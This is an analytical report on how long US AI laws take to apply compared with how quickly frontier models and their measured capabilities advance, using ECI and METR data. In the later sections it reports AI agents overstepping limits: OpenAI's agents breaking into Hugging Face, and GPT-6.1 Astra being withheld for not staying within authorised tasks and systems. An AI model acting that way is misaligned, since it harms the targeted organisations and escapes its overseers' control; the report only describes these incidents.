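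The count could also start later than January 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener proposed SB 53's transparency requirements for frontier developers only in July 2025, as an amendment to the existing bill. The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0 in May and approved the final version 29 to 8 in September, so some senators evidently saw a difference. Counting from July, the transparency requirements took about six months to start applying.

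The right start date depends on what is being measured. July 2025 is the best start date for measuring how old the lawmakers' knowledge of AI was when the duties began, because they were still writing important parts of the text then. Californians waited 694 days for a frontier law, counting from when a legislator first formally proposed one. The usual figure of 359 days is the easiest to look up but doesn't measure either very well.

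Bills can look quicker still when a state copies a finished design. Illinois enacted its own frontier law, SB 315, in mid-2026, about nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, but much of the design it adopted was older than that. The consultancy KPMG, in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), describes SB 315 as based on the California and New York laws, with some additional requirements. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, calls it the third part of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set with shared definitions and core obligations, to which Illinois added independent audits. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills pending, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS.

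All of these figures also leave out the time spent preparing bills. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, 18 of which had published reports. Some of that work will have gone into later bills.

### Colorado's moving date

Colorado has had three application dates for its rules on AI in important decisions.

| Polis signed | Act | Duties due to apply | Days since SB 24-205 was introduced |
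|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | SB 24-205, the original law | 1 February 2026 | 662 |
| 28 August 2025 | SB 25B-004, the postponement | 30 June 2026 | 811 |
| 14 May 2026 | SB 26-189, the replacement | 1 January 2027 | 996 |

Lawmakers tried to amend the original law over two years and three legislative sessions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Technology companies objected to its costs, and many warned that it would drive business out of the state (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*). In an August 2025 special session, the legislature passed SB 25B-004. Its title, "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", suggests that its sponsors had wanted to do more, but the final version only delayed the law's effective date by five months. The bill went from introduction to signature in three days (Plural Policy, *SB 25B-004*, 2025).

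On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the original law, partly on free speech grounds. On 27 April the court approved a joint request to suspend the case and temporarily stop enforcement, the National Law Review reports. By the time senators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, enforcement already looked unlikely to begin in June as planned. The bill passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it 47 days before the old duties were due to start.

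No company ever had to comply with the law Colorado passed in 2024. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the general duty to take reasonable care against discrimination and the compulsory impact assessments. A company that uses automated technology to help decide on a loan or a job must tell the applicant. If the decision goes against the applicant, the company has 30 days to explain what part the technology played, and the applicant can ask to correct wrong data and have a person review the result. The new law covers only decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Until 2030, the attorney general must give most violators 60 days to fix a problem before taking them to court, so ordinary enforcement can't begin before March 2027.

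Colorado's 2024 law never began to apply, so it has no lead time from introduction to application. The 2026 law will have taken 245 days. The state will have taken 996 days, or nearly 33 months, from its first bill on the subject to the first day anyone must obey a law on it. That is longer than any single bill's total in the first table, even though Colorado's legislature is the only one there that passed a bill within a month of introduction.

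Like Colorado's and California's laws, TRAIGA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act had earlier versions. The National Law Review dates the first draft of TRAIGA, which resembled Colorado's original law, to December 2024, three months before the version that passed. Senators introduced an earlier TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. It passed the Senate but expired when that Congress ended.

| Law | From introduction of the successful bill to application | From introduction of the first attempt to application |
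|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 359 days | 694 days |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 245 days | 996 days |
| Texas TRAIGA | 293 days | Just over a year |
| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act | 488 days | 700 days |

Including the first attempt makes the lead time at least a quarter longer in each case, and four times as long in Colorado. Measured this way, an American AI law takes between one and three years.

### Bills that never finish

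Some bills never pass, even in a later form. *From Proposals to Enactment*, a poster by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tracked 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025. Three passed, none of them on AI safety, and lawmakers declined one. Eighty-nine (59%) stalled in committee, where the leadership can kill a bill by never scheduling it. Of the rest, 26 saw no action after introduction, 14 expired, and 13 reached a chamber's calendar but went no further. These numbers add up to 146, so four bills are unaccounted for.

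The poster's headline figure is an "action rate" of 4.23%, compared with 6.25% for bills on all subjects. Khan and colleagues define the rate as passed bills plus declined bills, divided by all proposed bills. With their own counts that would be

(3 + 1) / 150 = 2.7%.

The missing bills can't explain the difference, because four out of 94 is 4.26% and four out of 95 is 4.21%, so no total gives 4.23% if only four bills reached an outcome. Six out of 142 does, so the figure may come from a different version of the data, but that is a guess. *Position*, a 2026 ICML paper that argues for closing the gap between AI development and regulation, also gives 4.23%. If the figure is an error, it weakens the poster's case, because 2.7% is even further below the rate for all bills. The share of AI bills that became law or at least passed is lower still, at 2%.

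Khan and colleagues also looked for features that predict stalling. Of the 12 they tested, only the number of sponsors had a p-value below 0.05, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. They suggest that a broader coalition brings more debate. I find this surprising, and the evidence is thin.

With 12 tests, the usual correction lowers the significance threshold to about 0.004, so the p-value of 0.027 passes only if it already includes that correction.

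Some of the bills counted as stalled could still have advanced, because the data end in August 2025, when the current Congress had more than sixteen months left. Counting bills also exaggerates failure. The TAKE IT DOWN Act failed in one Congress and passed in the next, so a count of bills would record one failure and one success, although the policy succeeded.

States enact a larger share of their AI bills than Congress does, but most state bills fail too. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14 of them, or 7%. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, studied 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that most never reached a floor vote. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while support from both parties mattered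 most for enactment. They put the states' enactment rate at eight times the federal rate, which would be about 16% if the federal rate is the poster's 2%.

AI bills seem to fare worse than ordinary ones, at least early on. By 5 September 2025, the California Senate had passed 600 of the 864 bills its members introduced that year, according to its *Senate Weekly History* (2025). That figure covers only the first chamber, so it isn't fair to compare it with enactment rates.

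### What the failures do to the averages

Survivorship bias is drawing conclusions about a whole group from only the members that passed some selection. Suppose that three out of 150 bills pass, each in four months, and the other 147 expire in committee. The average lead time of the enacted laws is four months, and it would be the same if twice as many bills had failed. That average is therefore almost useless for predicting how soon a new bill is likely to become law.

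A calculation of how long bills take can include a pending bill by recording that it has taken at least the time since it was introduced. Medical researchers do the same with patients who are still alive at the end of a study, recording that each survived for at least a certain time. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar first introduced a Senate bill on AI safety on 15 November 2023, and in September 2026 they were revising it with Ted Cruz, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Its lead time is therefore at least 34 months. If the calculation included every federal AI bill this way, the median time to enactment would be undefined, because far fewer than half of them ever pass.

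The tables above are also biased towards speed. Legislators introduced all of these bills in 2024 or later, so any that became law by December 2026 took under three years, and slower ones are still pending or dead. The EU AI Act dates from 2021, so its lead time could be much longer. This explains part of the gap between Europe and the American states, but not all of it, because SB 53 and TRAIGA went from first draft to application in less time than the Council and Parliament needed to reach a deal.

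### Congress in 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, though its members proposed several in 2026. On 23 July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act with four other members of the House. It would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The same day, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers of advanced systems keep a way to shut them down. By mid-September other members had announced, but not yet introduced, a ban on superintelligence and a bill on rogue AI agents.

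These proposals had unusual momentum. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development in September. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and WLRN reported that the House had only one more week of work before breaking until after the midterm elections. On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

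A session deadline pushed Colorado's legislators to finish within weeks, but such deadlines put less pressure on Congress, where bills normally expire. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, 164 days after the Frontier Act was introduced. If both chambers have not passed the bill by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and its official lead time will restart.

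## How often do new frontier models appear?

OpenAI took 33 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic releases a new model about every six weeks, and some company sets a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) about every seven weeks. These are all measures of how often frontier models appear, but the longest interval is more than twenty times the shortest.

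### Flagship generations at OpenAI

| Model | Release | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | – |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 13 |

The last interval is less than half as long as the one before it, but three intervals are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI also chose which models got a new whole number.

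Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using the benchmarks that people paid most attention to at each time. It describes its method as naive and accepts that no single objective measure of long-term progress exists.

The flagship count leaves out GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, which OpenAI released between November 2025 and July 2026. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 Pro at almost 162, a gain about half as large as that from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The count also leaves out o1 and o3, which OpenAI named as a separate series. They were among its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

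### One developer's releases

Anthropic sells its Claude models in tiers. Haiku is the smallest, Sonnet is in the middle and Opus is larger. In June 2026 the company added Fable, which is more capable than the Opus model it was selling at the time. The dates below come from Epoch's list of scored models.

| Date | Claude model | Days since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | 3.7 Sonnet | – |
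| 22 May 2025 | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 87 |
| 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 75 |
| 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 55 |
| 15 October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | 16 |
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 40 |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 58 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | 12 |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | 24 |

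The median gap is 41 days. Gaps within 2025 averaged 55 days and those within 2026 only 28, so Anthropic's releases sped up.

News reports tend to count this way. Storyboard18's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.5 as pace of AI development accelerates* (2025) described Opus 4.5 as the company's third major release in two months, after Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. None of the three had the top ECI score when it was released, and Haiku 4.5 trailed the leader by seven points. Of the 14 models in the table, only Fable 5 set a record. A count like this mostly measures how quickly a company updates its products, which matters to its customers but is a poor measure of how fast the frontier is moving.

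Counting every developer's releases gives a much shorter interval between releases. In the 54 days after Fable 5 came out, Epoch's list shows 16 new models from ten companies, or one every three to four days. None of them beat Fable 5, and several were small, cheap models that were clearly not at the frontier.

### How the index works

Counting records requires a common scale for models tested on different benchmarks. Developers rarely run all their models on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark can no longer separate good models once they all score close to 100%. Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach.

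The calculation estimates three kinds of value, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*: a capability C for each model, a difficulty D for each benchmark, and a slope a, also for each benchmark. They are related by

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, more on an easier one and less on a harder one. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 points for its expected score to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and by about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

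Epoch estimates all these values together from the available scores. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes do little to distinguish models. Each model gets an average and a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model scoring 160 isn't twice as capable as one scoring 80.

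The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the rate at about 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 8 before. The estimate of 8 is less certain because it relies partly on models from before 2023, for which Epoch has little data. At 14 points a year, the best model would go from 20% to slightly above 80% on a benchmark like ARC-AGI in one year.

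The scores are only as reliable as the benchmark results behind them. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and it tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It also warns that developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate the model.

### Record-setting models since GPT-4

The table lists each model that took the lead, with scores from Epoch's September 2026 list.

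| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
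| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 144.6 | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
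| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | Still leading on 1 September |

In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that 17 models had led the index since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, for a median of about seven weeks. The table gives almost the same result, with a median of 48 days for the 16 completed leads after GPT-4's. GPT-4 led for nearly a year, more than three times as long as any later model.

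Some records raised the top score much more than others. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, while o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6. Two of the 17 records, o1-mini and o1, account for more than a third of the total gain since GPT-4. Most of the other gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

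The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents the July data as a sign of fiercer competition, with jumps that come faster but are smaller than those of GPT-4 and the early reasoning models. Recent jumps are indeed smaller than those of the early reasoning models, but the four jumps just before those models were smaller still, at 1.2 points or less, so the jumps haven't steadily shrunk over time.

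### Records and changes of lead

The Decoder also writes that the lead "has changed hands 17 times". The September list shows one company overtaking another only nine times by June 2026. In the other eight cases, one OpenAI model overtook another, as when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro.

There can also be more record-setting models than leaders, because two models released on the same day can both beat the previous record. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Both scored higher than any earlier model, but only GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead. The same thing happened on four other dates. In total, 17 dates produced 22 models that scored higher than every model released before that day.

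| What the count includes | Number after GPT-4, to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models that beat every model from an earlier date | 22 |
| Models that took the lead | 17 |
| Times the lead passed to a different company | 9 |

Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between laboratories. Its page is undated, but it lists a best score of 174, well above Fable 5's, so the count presumably includes changes after June.

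Epoch's July total of 17 doesn't count quite the same models as the 17 here, because Epoch recalculates every score when it adds new data. In June, Epoch scored Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, ProPakistani reported. In July, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, and by September Fable 5 led again. Without Fable 5, the September list has only 16 leaders after GPT-4, so Epoch's July count may have included GPT-4 itself or both models from one of the shared dates.

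One disputed record hardly affects a count of new models over two years, but it could change the count by a third or a half over a shorter period, such as the few months that some American states take to pass a law.

### Names and dates

A model with a higher version number may have been trained with less computation. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 3.8 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train GPT-4.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, though it labels the second estimate speculative. If both estimates are right, GPT-4.5 took almost six times as much computation. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher.

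A model can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the second scored 4.3 points higher. No new top-scoring model since o1 has raised the record by that much. An update can also lower a model's score. Epoch puts the June 2023 version of GPT-4 about four points below the March version, although their ranges overlap.

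Counting product names can overstate the number of new models, because a company may sell one model under two names. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic vets the organisations that use Mythos.

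Dates are a bigger problem than names when counting frontier models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after it released o1, but didn't release o3 until 16 April 2025. Epoch uses release dates, so o1 has the second-longest lead on the list. If Epoch used announcement dates, o1 would have led for three days and Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have led.

Even a model's release date can be ambiguous. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and a preview version on 31 March. Epoch's July analysis fits the earlier date, which means o1 led for 98 days. The September list uses the later date, which would mean o1 led for 104 days. That would contradict Epoch's observation that no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days or more.

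Some customers get a model long before the public does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before its public release. The July data include an early version of that model without a date or score, so it couldn't appear among the records however capable it was. Selected partners also had Fable 5.2 for some time before its launch, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report. GPT-6 Astra's date has a similar problem, since AFP reported that OpenAI first gave the model to selected customers on 3 September.

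Public release dates are later than the dates these early users got access, but the intervals between releases can still be accurate. If every developer held each model back for two months, every date would be two months late and the intervals would stay the same. The intervals become misleading when the delay varies, as it probably did in 2026, when developers restricted some models much more than others.

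### Pauses and a withheld release in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

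Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's releases show an obvious gap. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra two days later. A training pause mainly delays models that are still in training, so any effect on releases may only appear months later.

Fable 5's lead was unusually long. It was still first on 1 September, 84 days after its release, while the median lead was 48 days. The pauses can explain only part of this, because nearly half of those 84 days had passed before OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were behind the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, and the older GPT-5.5 Pro all scored within 1.5 points of Fable 5, so a slightly different set of benchmarks could have ended its lead much sooner.

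OpenAI's second pause was broader. By 25 September it had said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it was authorised to work on.

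The clearest effect on release frequency came from a model that OpenAI withheld. From GPT-5 to Astra, OpenAI released a new numbered version every eight weeks at the median, so an October release would have fitted its usual pattern. OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra but withheld it, so the release record shows a gap even though the company's capabilities had advanced.

Anthropic kept to its earlier pace, although its chief executive was among those calling for slower development. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Reuters reported, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The November launch came at most 48 days after the previous release, close to Anthropic's median gap of 41 days.

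Other companies also had new models by then. The Geek's Russian launch report, *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*, compares Fable 5.2 with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* carries a headline about OpenAI's new GPT-6 Cyber. Releases therefore seem to have continued at roughly the same rate as before into November, at least outside OpenAI's main line.

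It is harder to tell whether records did. Mediasat reports that Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 on nearly every test Anthropic ran, but a developer's comparison with one of its own models can't show that a model set a record on an index that covers every company.

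## How fast does measured capability grow?

The length of the software tasks that the best AI models can complete has doubled about every 200, 131 or 89 days, depending mainly on whether the calculation starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024. Within limits, doubling times show how much better each new model was, which a count of releases or records can't.

The figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures capability by time horizon, which expresses task length as the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

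### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, given only examples of the conversion. An eight-hour task involves making a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

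METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which suits times that differ by multiples. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human time. Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked each attempt pass or fail.

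Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

Suppose the best fit for a model is h = 120 minutes and β = 1. The curve then gives these success rates:

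| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The 50% figure is an average, so the chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

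METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line shows the horizon growing fourfold in 400 days, the doubling time is 200 days.

### The measured series

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. GPT-3.5 managed about 30 seconds, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). GPT-3 came between them, but OpenAI no longer offered the original when METR ran its tests, so METR used a substitute that OpenAI advertised as equivalent.

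The later values below use Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. Of these, the values up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate a correction METR made in March. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the range for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
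| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
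| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | METR calls values this high unreliable |

The intervals show how much a model's horizon might have differed if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind. For Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of over three and a half doublings. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together and leaves the trend's slope much the same.

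### Why the starting year matters so much

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, by fitting a line to models from 2019 to early 2025. METR repeated the calculation in January 2026 with models up to Opus 4.5, on both the old and the new tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
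|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The 196.5-day figure combines old and new measurements, because METR reused the old values for models from before 2023 instead of rerunning those models on the new tasks.

Horizons barely grew in the year after GPT-4. The version that OpenAI released in November 2023 was level with the first one, and GPT-4o reached only five minutes in May 2024. Over the next 560 days, the longest horizon rose from five minutes to 320, doubling six times, or once every 93 days. A trend line that starts in 2024 is steeper than one that starts in 2023 because it leaves out most of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and said they had low confidence in a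 trend based on those years alone.

The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Switching to the new set cut the two GPT-4 estimates by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones made the trend line steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Part of the speed-up since 2024 may come from the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although each is a tenfold increase. Frontier models crossed the easier range in 2024. After that, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. This is slower than doubling every 89 days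 but still much faster than the long-run rate, so the scale probably can't explain the whole speed-up.

Most estimates from later in 2026 put the doubling time at about four months, close to METR's figure for models since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) wrongly attributes the four-month figure to METR's original chart, which showed seven months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the index's recent growth of 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling every 130 days. This roughly supports the four-month estimate, but it isn't independent evidence because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

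Cotra's forecast shows how much the choice of trend can matter. In mid-January 2026 she expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of it staying below about 15 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours. She didn't take the exact number literally, but she concluded that her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

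### What the March 2026 correction changed

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. The strongest models pass most of the tasks in the set, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake inflated their 50% horizons. It also lowered 80% horizons for all models. According to METR (2026), removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

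A 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling. The frontier doubled six times between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, so the mistake can't have changed the recent doubling time by more than a few days.

METR also tested its other assumptions, mostly on Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though it would have passed more tasks. Its few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve of success rate against task length, so the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

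Leaving out the tasks whose solutions are public lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those solutions, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised information on the tasks responsible for the drop. METR suspects that a handful of tasks can move the result a long way. Allowing for errors in the human times would lower the horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of that range. Most of these alternatives reduce the estimate by less than one doubling and stay within its published interval.

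### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

METR needs tasks that a model usually fails, as well as tasks it usually passes, to locate a 50% point. The 2026 set has no task longer than 30 hours and only 31 of eight hours or more. Humans had timed only five of those 31, and the rest have estimated lengths. METR thinks four-fifths of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take 6 hours. The longest listed tasks are also the most likely to be overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data are usually too high.

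By early 2026 the best models could do many of the remaining tasks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the task set as nearly saturated. Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the estimate for Opus 4.6 was. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows METR's rule of leaving models with time horizons above 16 hours out of the trend line. The rule is sensible, but it excludes the models most likely to show an acceleration or a slowdown. The old task set therefore can't show how fast horizons grew after the spring of 2026.

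### The 80% horizon and cyber tasks

A model that fails half the time has limited use in unsupervised work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that METR's headline number doesn't account for reliability, which he regards as the main weakness of generative AI. He also points out that models have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if they must succeed 80% of the time.

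Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons, which set a stricter standard, were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons has been less stable recently. METR's March analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. The shallow fitted curve probably exaggerates the gap, since other reasonable fits raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100%. Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, which is well inside the range METR's tasks cover.

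The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). On the Institute's own cyber tasks, the newest models exceeded the earlier trend. Cyber capability may therefore be doubling faster than every four months, although success on test tasks isn't the same as success against a defended network.

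### New measurements in late 2026

METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

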